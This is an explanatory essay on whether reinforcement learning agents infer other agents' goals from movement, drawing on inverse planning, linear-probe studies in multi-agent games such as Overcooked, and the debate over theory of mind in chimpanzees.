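# Do reinforcement learning agents infer the goals of others from their movement?

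## What it means to infer a goal from movement

Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to do from what they have done so far. People depend on it whenever they share a job without talking. Suppose two workers enter a workshop with a workstation at each end. Each station needs one person, and the two have made no plan. If one starts walking towards the station on the right, the other will usually head for the one on the left, well before the first has sat down.

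A robot could take the second worker's place, steered by a program that has learned entirely by trial and error. Nobody tells the program where its partner is heading or gives it a procedure for guessing. After enough practice, it too turns left when the partner drifts right, as if it knew where the partner was going. The turn alone doesn't show that the program has inferred anything about its partner, because something much simpler than inference could produce it.

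### How an agent learns to share a task

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it chooses an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns what it observes (and remembers) into actions, to increase the total reward over an episode. Later rewards usually count for a little less than immediate ones. Many training methods also estimate a Q-value, written Q(s, a), which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s. In the workshop, a step to the left has a high Q-value when the partner is about to occupy the right-hand station. The reward there might be a point for every staffed station, minus a point for every collision, with nothing added for knowing what the partner wants.

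A team at the University of Tartu studied a slightly larger version of this problem in *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022). Three agents move on a flat surface and have to cover three landmarks without communicating. The reward falls as the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent grows, and it falls further with every collision, so the agents do best when each covers a different landmark. Each agent's policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 units. During training, the algorithm MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) uses the observations and actions of all three agents to estimate Q-values. After training, each agent acts only on its own observation.

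That observation consists of 14 numbers: the agent's own velocity and position, and the positions of the three landmarks and the two other agents relative to itself. It doesn't include the other agents' velocities. The network also has no memory, so it computes each action from the current observation alone. The agents therefore observe only their partners' current positions, not their movement, and a partner halfway between two landmarks produces the same numbers whichever way it is travelling. The Tartu team concede that judging intentions from a single observation is "rather simplistic", but they regard it as a building block for inferring more complex intentions.

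A single frame can omit information an agent needs to choose well, a problem called partial observation. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, illustrate this with the video game Pong. One frame shows where the ball is but not how fast or in which direction it is moving, and a player needs the direction to place the paddle. One remedy is to feed the network several recent frames at once. Another is to use a recurrent network, which carries some of its activations (the numbers inside it while it processes an input) from one time step to the next as a memory state. Hausknecht and Stone built a recurrent network and tested it on a version of Pong that blanked out each frame with probability one half. The network received one frame at a time and still played well, and individual memory units responded to events such as the ball bouncing off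 a paddle. They found no systematic advantage over stacked frames when both networks had the same length of history, so what matters is that the network receives the history, whichever method supplies it.

With only a snapshot, an agent in the workshop can respond to where its partner stands, but it needs some record of the past to respond to the path the partner took.

### Theory of mind, and whose belief is in question

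Psychologists call this kind of ability theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff (1978) defined it as attributing mental states to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe these states directly and because attributing them can help predict behaviour. They showed a chimpanzee, Sarah, videotapes of a man struggling to reach bananas, then had her choose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials.

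Premack and Woodruff did not think that this score settled the matter. Sarah might have matched objects in the photograph to objects in the film, but they ruled this out by putting every object in every scene. She might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it, which the first experiment could not exclude. Or she might have understood what the man wanted. They also distinguished imputing a purpose to the man from imputing knowledge to him. An animal that imputed only purposes would have "a theory of mind restricted to purpose". Inferring a partner's goal from movement falls within this restricted kind.

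Inferring beliefs is different from inferring goals, and the standard test for it uses a false belief. In the Sally–Anne task, adapted from an experiment by Wimmer and Perner, somebody moves Sally's chocolate while she is away, and a child has to predict where she will look for it. Bloom and German (2000) explain that a child who passes understands that Sally's mental state, rather than the state of the world, causes her action. If her belief were true, the child could answer correctly just by knowing where the chocolate is.

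The word "belief" can be confusing here because it can mean either the agent's estimate of its partner's goal or a belief that the agent attributes to the partner. Suppose the right-hand workstation has lost power and the partner has not noticed. The partner takes a step to the right, and the agent now estimates a 0.73 probability that the partner is heading for that station. This estimate can be wrong and will change with the next step. Statisticians would call it a belief, but it is the agent's own. To attribute a belief to the partner, the agent would have to represent that the partner thinks the station is working when it is not. An agent could be excellent at estimating goals without being able to represent someone else's error.

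Machine-learning research has used the term theory of mind for both abilities. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained an observer, a neural network that watches agents in a small grid world and predicts what they will do without acting alongside them. It learned to infer the agents' goals and, in separate experiments, to predict their beliefs, including false ones. More recent work on coordination often requires less. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), theory of mind means estimating which intention from a fixed list a partner has, such as picking up an onion in the cooking game Overcooked, and the network learns from correct labels that the game supplies. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) criticizes the field for working without an agreed formal definition.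 He argues that a machine with a theory of mind should be able to explain why people act as they do as well as predict their actions, which a program that only extrapolates their trajectories cannot do. That seems a reasonable requirement for the full concept, but in the workshop an estimate of the partner's goal that guides the agent's choice would be enough.

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, separate the two abilities by design. Their simulated pedestrians choose among 24 places, all of them open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that some have closed. If someone stops visiting a favourite café, her tastes may have changed or she may think it has shut, and her latest walk alone is not enough to tell which. The network therefore estimates preferences and beliefs separately by comparing long-run habits with recent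 trips, then predicts the destination from both estimates and the current path. It can learn this because the simulator supplies the true beliefs and preferences during training. Doering and colleagues warn that without such labels, nobody can tell a model that infers mental states from one that has learned "a behavioral correlate". This warning fully applies to agents trained on task reward alone, because they have no such labels.

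### Inverse planning as a yardstick

To judge whether an agent infers goals well, or at all, we need an account of which goals the evidence supports. The usual account is inverse planning, which *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares to vision. Computer graphics produces an image from a scene, and vision infers the scene from the image. Similarly, planning produces actions from a goal, and an observer who assumes that people plan more or less sensibly can infer the goal by asking which one would make those actions sensible.

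Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. In the form that *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses, with a product over all the moves so far:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × ∏ P(a | s, g)

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(s, a))

Here g is a possible goal and P(g) is its prior probability, before the partner has moved. P(a | s, g) is the probability that someone with goal g would take action a in state s. The observer multiplies these together for each goal, then rescales the results to add up to one. This gives the posterior, the probability of each goal given the movement so far.

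The lower line describes how a person with a given goal behaves. Q_g(s, a) is the value of an action to someone who wants g. It is part of the observer's model of the partner and is separate from the Q-values an agent uses to learn its own task. The number β sets how reliably the partner takes the better action. At β = 0 the partner moves at random, so the movement carries no information about the goal. At a very high β the partner almost always takes the better action, so a single step in the wrong direction for a goal nearly rules that goal out.

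These formulas do not include beliefs. Baker and colleagues assume that the person being observed can see the whole environment, so her beliefs match the facts and only her goal has to be inferred. An observer can therefore do this basic kind of inverse planning perfectly and still fail the Sally–Anne task.

### A corridor with a goal at each end

A partner stands in the middle of a corridor, with one workstation at the left end and one at the right. The observer starts with equal priors. Let β be 0.5, and let Q be +1 for a step towards the goal and −1 for a step away from it. (Only the gap between the two values matters. Charging one unit of cost per step gives the same gap, since a step away costs one unit to take and another to undo.)

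A partner who wants the right-hand station steps right with probability e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), or 0.73, and one who wants the left-hand station steps right with probability 0.27. The ratio of these probabilities is e, about 2.72, so each step to the right multiplies the odds on the right-hand goal by e, and each step to the left divides them by e. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* also describes a much cruder rule, that the goal is probably whatever the partner most recently moved towards. Baker and colleagues treat this as the extreme case in which the partner may switch goals after every move, so only the last move counts. The table applies both rules to the same walk, with the two goals equally likely at each possible switch.

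| Partner's moves so far | Odds on the right-hand goal | Probability by inverse planning | Probability by the last move alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Right | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Right, right | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Right, right, right | 20.1 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Right, right, right, left | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

For the first three steps, both methods favour the right-hand station, and an agent using either would go left. They disagree after the step back. Inverse planning treats that step as weak evidence against the right-hand station, outweighed by the three earlier steps, while the last-move rule switches to favouring the left-hand station. Baker and colleagues found that people's judgments in simple mazes fit inverse planning better than the last-move rule when the two disagree.

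The priors matter as much as the steps. If the partner has taken the left-hand station on nine days out of ten, the odds on the right-hand goal start at one to nine. Two steps to the right raise its probability only to 0.45, so the observer should still favor the left-hand goal until a third step raises it to 0.69. Using knowledge of a partner's habits is therefore a legitimate part of inference, but the observer is no longer inferring the goal from movement if movement has no effect on its estimate.

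In the corridor, the posterior depends only on how many more steps the partner has taken to the right than to the left, which is its displacement from the starting point. If every walk begins in the middle, an agent that sees only the partner's current position and has no memory can match inverse planning at every step. This problem also affects real experiments. Varying the starting points makes the two methods disagree. For example, if the partner starts four steps to the right of the middle and walks two steps left, inverse planning gives the right-hand goal a probability of 0.12. A rule based on position relative to the middle gives 0.88, because the partner is still two steps to the right of the middle.

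The formula has limits as a yardstick. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2021) points out that it covers only low-level slips, where the partner knows the best route and sometimes missteps. It does not cover a partner who set out with a bad plan or with the wrong goal in mind. The step back in the corridor might be a slip, but it might equally be a change of mind or a detour to collect a tool. Baker and colleagues wrote separate versions of their model for changing goals and for subgoals. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) went further in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. They modelled a partner who plans a little, acts, and then plans again, which allowed them to infer goals accurately even from walks that backtracked or failed. The right posterior depends on what the partner is like, so an agent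 that departs from the simple formula has not necessarily reasoned badly.

Agreement with the formula also doesn't show how an agent arrived at its answer. Rabinowitz and colleagues' observer network came close to the Bayes-optimal predictions for simple random agents, although nobody had built Bayes' rule into it.

### Three explanations for the same turn

The trained agent that goes left when its partner drifts right may have inferred a goal. If so, the agent has a belief-like variable, an internal quantity that represents its partner's destination, changes as evidence comes in, can be wrong, and guides what the agent does. Researchers look for such variables with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a chosen fact from a network's activations, and with interventions, which change the activations to see whether behaviour changes too. An agent that infers goals should also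 take the layout of the room into account. In one of the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, a wall has a gap in it. A person who walks around the wall is probably not heading for the goal just beyond the gap, since a person who wanted that goal would have gone through. If the gap were closed, the same walk would not be evidence against that goal.

The agent may instead follow a rule over visible cues, such as "take the station farther from the partner". The rule exploits a behavioural regularity, which is a reliable link between what the agent observes and what earns reward, and it contains no representation of a goal. This alternative is well known in the study of animal behaviour. *Chimpanzee minds* describes a "behavioral abstraction hypothesis", on which chimpanzees sort behaviour into categories, learn what tends to follow each, and adjust their own behaviour without interpreting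 any of it in terms of mental states. Rules like these can be elaborate. A rule is a shortcut when it solves a test meant to measure goal inference, and a shortcut solves the corridor test perfectly when the starting point is fixed.

The agent may instead have a habit fitted to familiar partners. If its training partner always ended up on the right, the agent could always correctly go left without looking at the partner. Agents that learn together can develop such habits without anyone intending it. In one training run of the Tartu experiment, each of the three agents developed a favourite landmark, and one of them went to the same landmark in 99% of episodes. A partner of that agent could do very well using only the prior in the formula, but it would stop doing well if the familiar agent were replaced with one that preferred a different landmark.

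## The view that task reward alone produces models of partners

If an agent earns more task reward by remembering how its partner has moved and working out where the partner is going, then enough practice should teach it to do so, even without a separate reward for modelling the partner, a network component built for the purpose, or access to the right answers. Experimenters can test a further prediction, that an agent has no reason to learn to track a partner's goal when that goal doesn't affect what the agent should do.

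### When it pays to know a partner

Let z stand for something about the partner that the agent cannot see, such as its destination or its skill. The partner's behaviour depends on z, so an agent that watches for a while can form a posterior over its possible values, written b(z). For a single choice that settles the outcome, the best action is the one with the highest value averaged over the posterior:

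best action = the a that maximises Σ b(z) Q(s, z, a)

Here Q(s, z, a) is the agent's Q-value if the partner's trait is z, and the sum runs over the possible values of z.

In the workshop, if the partner is heading right, an agent that goes left earns 2 points, one for each staffed station. An agent that goes right earns 0, because the two collide at one station and leave the other empty. An agent that ignores its partner therefore earns 1 point on average. Now suppose the agent sees the partner take one step, with the same β of 0.5 as in the corridor, and must choose after the partner has passed behind a pillar. An agent that remembers the step and goes the other way chooses correctly 73% of the time and earns 1.46 points on average. If it sees three steps and goes opposite to the majority, it is right 82% of the time and earns 1.64. The gain comes entirely from memory, since the agent's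 view at the moment of choice is the same in every case.

The agent can earn this reward without the whole posterior. It should go left whether the probability of the right-hand goal is 0.95, as after three steps to the right, or 0.73, as after two to the right and one to the left. At the moment of choice, a memory that held only "mostly right" would be as good as one that held the exact probability. The exact probability starts to matter if the agent has a third option, such as a job in the middle of the room worth 1.6 points whatever the partner does. Going left is worth twice the probability that the partner is heading right, so it beats the middle job only when that probability exceeds 0.8. The agent should now go left at 0.95 and stay in the middle at 0.73, and it will lose reward if its memory does not distinguish the two cases.

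The incentive to track a partner's movements can also disappear. Suppose that only the agent can operate the left-hand station and that staffing it earns ten points. Going left is then best wherever the partner is heading, so remembering the partner's steps would not earn the agent any more points. The agent might still retain some trace of those steps, but not because the reward favored it.

### What a successful agent has to remember

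Control theorists have known for decades that an agent that tracks the posterior over the hidden state can act as well as one that remembers everything it has seen. This does not show that a successful agent must track a posterior or anything like it. The 2025 paper *General agents contain world models* took a step toward showing that it must, by proving that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. However, the proof covers fully observed environments, and an agent cannot observe its partner's goal.

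Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, deal with the hidden case. Their agent faces one of several conditions, with no label to identify which. Suppose that two conditions lead to the same visible state but call for different actions there. Yamin and colleagues prove that any agent that does nearly as well as possible under both must have different things in memory in the two cases. If it reaches the state at the same time under both conditions, the bound is

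difference in memory ≥ 1 − 2ε / (ρ γᵗ Δ)

The difference is 0 if each memory state has the same probability under both conditions, and 1 if no memory state occurs under both. The shortfall ε is the most reward the agent loses, under either condition, compared with an agent that knew the condition from the start. Δ is the gap in value between right and wrong actions at the shared state, ρ is the probability of reaching that state, and γᵗ is the discount on rewards received t steps into the episode.

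A partner with a fixed destination fits this description, although the theorem was not written with partners in mind. In the workshop with the pillar, Δ is 2 points, ρ is 1, and the discount hardly matters. The agent that remembers one step earns 1.46 points where full knowledge would earn 2, so ε is 0.54. Any agent that does this well against both kinds of partner must have a difference in memory of at least 0.46. Remembering one step provides exactly that difference, because the memory holds "right" 73% of the time when the partner is heading right and 27% of the time when it is heading left. If a single action were good enough under both conditions, the theorem would require no difference, as Yamin and colleagues point out.

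Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reaches a similar conclusion from average performance over many tests, without requiring success on each. The proof turns prediction into a series of bets between two outcomes. If the better bet wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, then it loses a fraction

δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

of the success it could have had. With odds of 73 to 27, an agent that loses only 5% in this way makes the worse bet about 8% of the time. An agent that stored two different histories as the same memory state would have to bet the same way after both, and if the histories favour opposite outcomes, it would lose heavily on one of them. Low average losses therefore rule out such confusions. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this type can force an agent to make distinctions that its goals never test, and a shared job usually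 tests far fewer predictions than the proof assumes.

Both theorems describe agents that already perform well, and neither specifies what form the memory must take. In the pillar example, the agent could store "the partner is probably going right" or merely "the partner stepped right". Either would satisfy the bound, so the theorems don't rule out the objection that the agent succeeds by applying a simple rule to visible cues.

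*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) gives a reason to expect that training will also find such memories. It analyses agents with memory that meet a new task in every episode, drawn at random from some collection. Training increases the average reward over the collection, and the policy with the highest average is the one a Bayesian reasoner would follow if it took the collection as its prior and updated on each observation. If the tasks differ only in the partner, the population of training partners becomes the prior. The network learns to make these updates through training alone, provided that it is large enough and training gets close to the best policy.

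### Posterior-like memory in trained networks

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik et al., 2020) tested this theory on 14 small tasks whose optimal solutions are known. In ten of them, a recurrent network had to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next toss of a coin with an unknown bias. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The bias or the payouts changed with every 20-step episode. After training, the networks' predictions and winnings were almost indistinguishable from those of an ideal Bayesian.

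Mikulik and colleagues then compared what the two kinds of agent store in memory. For the coin, an ideal observer only has to count heads and tails. They trained a separate network to translate the recurrent network's memory state into the ideal observer's state, and the translated state led to the same outputs on nearly all tasks. Translation in the opposite direction was less accurate, probably because the recurrent networks store more than they need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave a network in different states.

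Finding a fact in an agent's memory does not show that training put it there. Mikulik and colleagues could often match an untrained network's memory to the ideal observer's state about as closely as a trained network's. They suspect a "reservoir effect", in which a large recurrent network with random weights tends to send each sequence of inputs to a different memory state, so its memory contains the relevant facts along with other information about the inputs.

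Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, compared recurrent networks' memory with an ideal observer's beliefs before and after training. The networks learned only to predict upcoming reward, a single number, in simulations of experiments with mice. In one task, a reward follows an odour after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds, except in one trial in ten, when no reward comes. The longer the wait, the more likely it is that no reward will come, and an ideal observer would track that probability. A linear readout of the trained networks' memory accounted for 67% of the variance in the ideal observer's beliefs, which ranged over 25 hidden states, compared with 41% before training. In a version where the reward always came, the figures were 61% and 38%.

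However, Hennig and colleagues found that networks with only two units predicted reward accurately, even though they encoded the beliefs much less well than networks with 50 units. Training most clearly affected how the networks' memory changed over time. In this task, an odour should affect the beliefs for longer than a reward does. Every trained 50-unit network showed this difference, but the untrained ones did not. Tracking how a memory updates may therefore be a stricter test than reading facts from it at one moment.

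Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, report the closest match to the prediction about irrelevant traits. In one of their tasks, an agent learns at the start of a long corridor whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end, and has to remember this until it arrives. They measured how much information the agent's memory carried about the ideal posterior, and found that it rose during training along with the reward. They then added randomly drifting quantities that the agent could partly observe but that had no bearing on the treasure. During training, the memory again gained information about the useful variables, but it lost information about the useless ones. With four useless quantities, it still held more information about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them.

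All these learners worked alone. To an agent, a partner's goal is another hidden variable, but unlike a coin, whose bias is fixed, a partner may respond to what the agent does. The argument therefore requires evidence from agents that share a task.

### Reading destinations from a snapshot

*Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* describes an early test of this view with three agents that cover three landmarks. After 100,000 training episodes, the Tartu team froze the networks and recorded their activations over 4,000 more episodes of 25 time steps each. For each time step, they trained a linear probe to predict from one agent's activations which landmark another agent would cover at the end of the episode. They tested each probe on held-out episodes and excluded episodes in which one of the other agents did not finish on exactly one landmark.

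The agents' favourite landmarks were a problem for this method, since a probe could score well by always giving the same answer. The team therefore probed agents from a modified version of training that shuffled the order of the agents in every episode, so that no agent could learn what to expect of the partner listed first. (The favourites also caused trouble when the team swapped in partners with fixed destinations.)

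Probes trained on the first of the two hidden layers predicted the partner's final landmark with 55 to 80% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, and improved as the episode went on. The Tartu team reported 50 to 70% in the original 2018 version of the study. Accuracy was lower for the second layer and close to chance for the raw observation and the agent's actions.

The first layer's only source of information is the raw observation, so the comparison between them implies that the network must have transformed the observation into a form that makes the partner's destination easier to read. The transformation may be fairly simple. A linear probe cannot calculate distances from coordinates, but a hidden layer can partly do so, and the landmark nearest the partner is often a good guess at its destination. The Tartu team suggest this explanation for why the probes beat chance at the first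 time step. The agents see only a snapshot, so none of this involves inferring goals from movement.

The 33% baseline is also rather low. An agent's activations reveal its own destination better than they reveal other agents' destinations, and agents that coordinate well finish on different landmarks. A probe that detected only the agent's own plan could therefore rule out one landmark and be right about half the time. Only the upper part of the range is well above that figure.

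Even at the last time step, the probes did not reach 100% accuracy. The Tartu team think the agents do not need the missing information, because an agent only has to know whether its own intended landmark will be free, not which partner will take which of the other two. If this is right, the agents have kept only the part of the posterior that changes the best action, as the theory predicts. It is less certain that they use this information, because the team read the activations without altering them. The probes therefore show that information about destinations is present in the first layer, but not that it affects the agent's actions.

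### Learning how fast a partner works

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, studied agents with memory in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn reward for every soup they deliver. The cooks have two subtasks, preparing ingredients and serving. Each partner has a cooldown for each subtask, which is the number of time steps it must wait between actions, so a partner might be quick with onions and slow with bowls. The agent cannot see the cooldowns, but it can decide at every step which subtask its partner works on. It delivers more soups if it assigns each partner to the subtask that partner does best, so it has a strong reason to use its memory.

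The agent's network has a recurrent layer of 128 units and no part dedicated to modelling others. Its reward came only from the kitchen task, although early in training the team gave extra reward for steps such as putting an onion in the pot. The team trained recurrent agents under three conditions. Some worked with many different partners and could assign them to subtasks. Others could also assign subtasks but had only one partner. A third group worked with many partners but could not influence them. The team also trained a network without memory.

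Agents with memory and varied training partners delivered more soups than agents without memory or agents trained with only one partner, and they were better at assigning partners the subtasks that suited them. To see what the agents remembered, the team trained linear probes to recover the partner's two speeds from the agent's memory, averaged from the start of the episode up to a given moment. The probes initially did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they improved as the episode went on, especially for agents that had trained with varied partners and could direct them.

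Accuracy was much lower for agents that could not influence their partners, which agrees with the prediction that agents remember what is useful to them. Similarly, the paper's appendix notes that when Mon-Williams and colleagues made the agent work faster, it settled on a policy that did not depend on its partner, presumably because a fast enough cook can work well with any partner.

The results for agents that had trained with a single partner are harder to explain. Their partner's speeds never varied, so they had nothing to infer during training. Yet the probes recovered new partners' speeds from these agents' memories, and did so better than from the memories of agents that had trained with many partners but could not direct them. The reservoir effect may explain some of this, since any recurrent network that observes a slow partner will end up in a different state from one that observes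 a fast partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues did not probe an untrained network, which would have shown how large the effect is. Dividing the data by random seed also made the probes' task easier, because each probe was tested on partners whose speeds had already appeared in other episodes in its training data.

In a second experiment, the team replaced the partner partway through. During training, this happened in half of the episodes, at an unpredictable moment. In the test, the team always made the change at step 300 of 600, replacing a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients with one that was fast at serving. The rate of soup production rose again after the change, and the agent moved its new partner mostly to serving. Its memory also shifted from the region typical of fast preparers to the one typical of fast servers. An agent that had classified its partner only once would have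 kept giving the new partner the job that suited the old one.

In a third experiment, the agents could not see their partner or what it did. They received only their own position and orientation and whatever they were holding. The partner always prepared ingredients, and partners differed in how often they acted at random. Recurrent agents trained with a range of such partners averaged 9.43 soups per episode with new ones, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. These agents had no subtask to assign, so knowing a partner's ability is evidently useful for more than directing it. But the team reported only soup counts for this experiment, not probe results. The agents may have estimated their partner's competence, or they may have learned to fetch an onion themselves whenever a soup was slow to appear.

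The new partners in the main experiment were fairly similar to the old ones. Training used cooldowns of 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, and testing used 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10. Two of the test values, 2 and 3, also appeared in training, and the others were each one step from a training value. For each kitchen layout and type of agent, the team trained five copies and kept the one with the highest reward. The results therefore show what reward can produce in a good run, but give little evidence of how often it does so.

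The larger limitation for the question of goals is that the agent chooses its partner's subtask, so it never has to infer what the partner is trying to do. It learns how well the partner does the subtask. Abilities and goals can both be examples of z in the theory, but a goal has to be inferred from the direction of movement and can change with every trip across the kitchen, whereas these speeds stayed fixed for long stretches.

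Mon-Williams and colleagues did not intervene on the agents' memory either. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports interventions of this kind on an agent trained on reward alone to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The experimenters used trained probes to write a chosen plan into the agent's activations and see whether the agent would carry it out. Altering the third layer changed the agent's own route as intended in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random probes. The equivalent in Overcooked would be to write "slow at serving" into the memory of an agent whose partner serves quickly and see whether the agent moves that partner to the onions.

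### Partners with their own strategies and goals

Two papers from 2026 extend this work to partners with different goals. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in each of 100 rounds. A player scores more in a round by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. The learning agents played half their games against each other and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen habits, such as usually cooperating after the other player has cooperated. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

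Agents that had trained against the simple opponents learned to identify an opponent's habits from its early moves and to switch to the reply that earned the most reward within the same game. In the mixed population, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues attribute this to the same adaptability, because an agent that adjusts to its opponent can be pressured by it, and two such agents pressure each other into cooperating more. Cooperation gave way to mutual defection when the team either removed the simple opponents or told the agents whom they were playing.

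The collapse after identification is good evidence for the link between need and inference, because the experiment removed the need but kept the variety of opponents. The evidence is indirect, though, because the team inferred what the agents had learned from how they played and did not examine their memories. One of the two training methods also taught the network to predict its opponent's moves, which goes beyond task reward, but the other used reward alone and gave similar results. Opponents in this game also simply choose between two options, so inferring a strategy from their moves differs from inferring a destination from how somebody walks.

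*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026), by researchers who had all worked on the Overcooked study, includes a task that involves both goals and movement. In this task, one of two in the paper, a pair of agents moves around a grid with a tile in each corner. A corner tile gives a reward only if both agents occupy it, and each agent is rewarded for some corners and not for others. A tile in the centre gives a smaller reward to an agent on its own. The learning agent sees its partner's location and a slightly noisy signal of the partner's goals. When the two had no goal in common, the sensible choice was the centre. An agent trained by a standard method on reward alone went there less than 30% of the time, and otherwise waited in a corner for a partner that had no reason to come. It had been given the partner's goals almost directly, so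 it failed in using the information.

In the other task, agents collect fruit, some of which takes two agents to pick. Taylor-Davies and colleagues used this task to compare two versions of their method, one of which also learned to predict the partner's next action. Adding this prediction raised the average reward by only 5.5% when there was a clear signal of the partner's goals, by 95.2% when the signal was very noisy, and by 142.6% when there was no signal and the partner's behaviour was the only clue to its goals.

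These figures leave open whether reward is enough. Training the agents to predict their partner more than doubled what they earned, specifically when they had to infer a goal from behaviour, but the part of the network that learned to predict was also the only part with a memory. The version without it chose its goals from the current observation alone, so it could not have pieced together a partner's path however strong the incentive. The gain might come from the prediction objective, the memory, or both. Telling them apart would require testing an agent with the same memory and no prediction objective.

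## The view that behavioural regularities explain the results

Sceptics can accept that trained agents coordinate well and that probes can read facts about partners from their activations, but they doubt that the agents infer goals. An agent sees positions, movements and finished soups but never a goal, so any response to a partner's goal is also a response to something visible. A rule linking the visible cues directly to the response would produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward. Researchers who study animals developed this argument years before anyone applied it to neural networks, mostly in a long dispute about chimpanzees.

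### A rule for every inference

In *Chimpanzee minds*, Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk start from an ability that both sides grant. A chimpanzee who sees another purse his lips while his hair bristles can class this as a threat display and expect a charge. Suppose that she also thinks he is angry. She cannot see anger, so she must have inferred it from the display. To do that, she must already have the category "threat display", which is enough to predict the charge. Povinelli and Vonk ask what causal role is left for the idea of anger.

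Proponents of this view accept that chimpanzees have rich mental representations, including abstract categories of behaviour, so they are not behaviourists. They reject the suggestion that the only alternative to a theory of mind is a long list of learned responses to particular stimuli. The dispute is over whether the animal represents only behaviour or also mental states. The mentalistic explanation contains everything in the behavioural one and adds mental states, which undercuts the common argument that it is simpler.

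The same point holds for any agent that infers goals. Let h be everything the agent has seen its partner do. The agent computes a posterior from h and chooses an action from the posterior:

posterior = f(h), action = g(posterior), so action = g(f(h))

For every inference an agent could make from visible behaviour, there is a rule that leads directly from that behaviour to the same response, so no record of what the agent did, however long, can exclude such a rule. But an animal or a network may not be able to learn it. A partner who takes ten steps, each to the left or the right, can produce 1,024 different sequences, and learning the right response to each one separately would take a great deal of practice. The sceptic needs a short rule that covers them all, and whether one exists depends on the task.

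The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has argued the sceptical case for both animals and infants. *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (Heyes, 1998) reviewed two decades of research and concluded that it had made no substantial progress towards showing that apes have concepts such as "want" and "know". *False belief in infancy* (Heyes, 2014) offered an alternative explanation for infants that doesn't involve rules about behaviour. In the best-known experiment, 15-month-olds watched a woman put a toy in a green box and then reach towards that box twice more. While she was away, the toy moved to a yellow box. The infants looked longer if she then reached for the yellow box than for the green one, as though they expected her to search where she had left the toy.

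Heyes points out that the infants had seen the woman reach towards green three times and never towards yellow, so the reach towards yellow was newer to them. They had also seen the toy travel towards yellow, which should have made that direction more familiar, but the woman's sudden return may have disrupted their memory of it. On this account, the infants' looking depends on colours, shapes and movements, and on forgetting. A trained agent could also succeed by responding to something other than its partner's behaviour. For example, an Overcooked agent might fetch an onion whenever a soup was late. Heyes is more hopeful than many sceptics, and thinks that careful experiments can distinguish reading minds from reading behaviour.

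### Chimpanzees competing for food

The experiments at the centre of the dispute rely on the fact that a dominant chimpanzee takes nearly all the food it can see and reach. In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) put a dominant and a subordinate on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food. Doors raised a little at the bottom let each animal look in and see the other looking. In the critical trials, one piece lay in the open and the other lay on the subordinate's side of a small barrier, hidden from the dominant. When the doors opened, subordinates went for the hidden piece much more often than for the visible one.

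A subordinate chimpanzee could get the food hidden from the dominant by watching which piece the dominant approached and taking the other. Hare and colleagues therefore gave subordinates a small head start, so that they had to choose before the dominant came in. On some trials, they also kept the dominant's door closed until the subordinate had chosen. Subordinates still preferred the hidden food, and the researchers concluded that chimpanzees know what others can and cannot see.

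Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, repeated the work in eight experiments with seven chimpanzees. They measured separately which piece of food the subordinate went for first and which pieces it ended up with. Only the first choice bears on what the subordinate knows, because a dominant that grabs the visible piece and leaves will let the subordinate have the hidden one anyway. As before, the subordinates ended up with more hidden food, but they didn't consistently go for it first. Those that tended to approach the hidden food first did so whether or not the barrier blocked the dominant's view, which suggests they were following a rule such as "take the food by the barrier".

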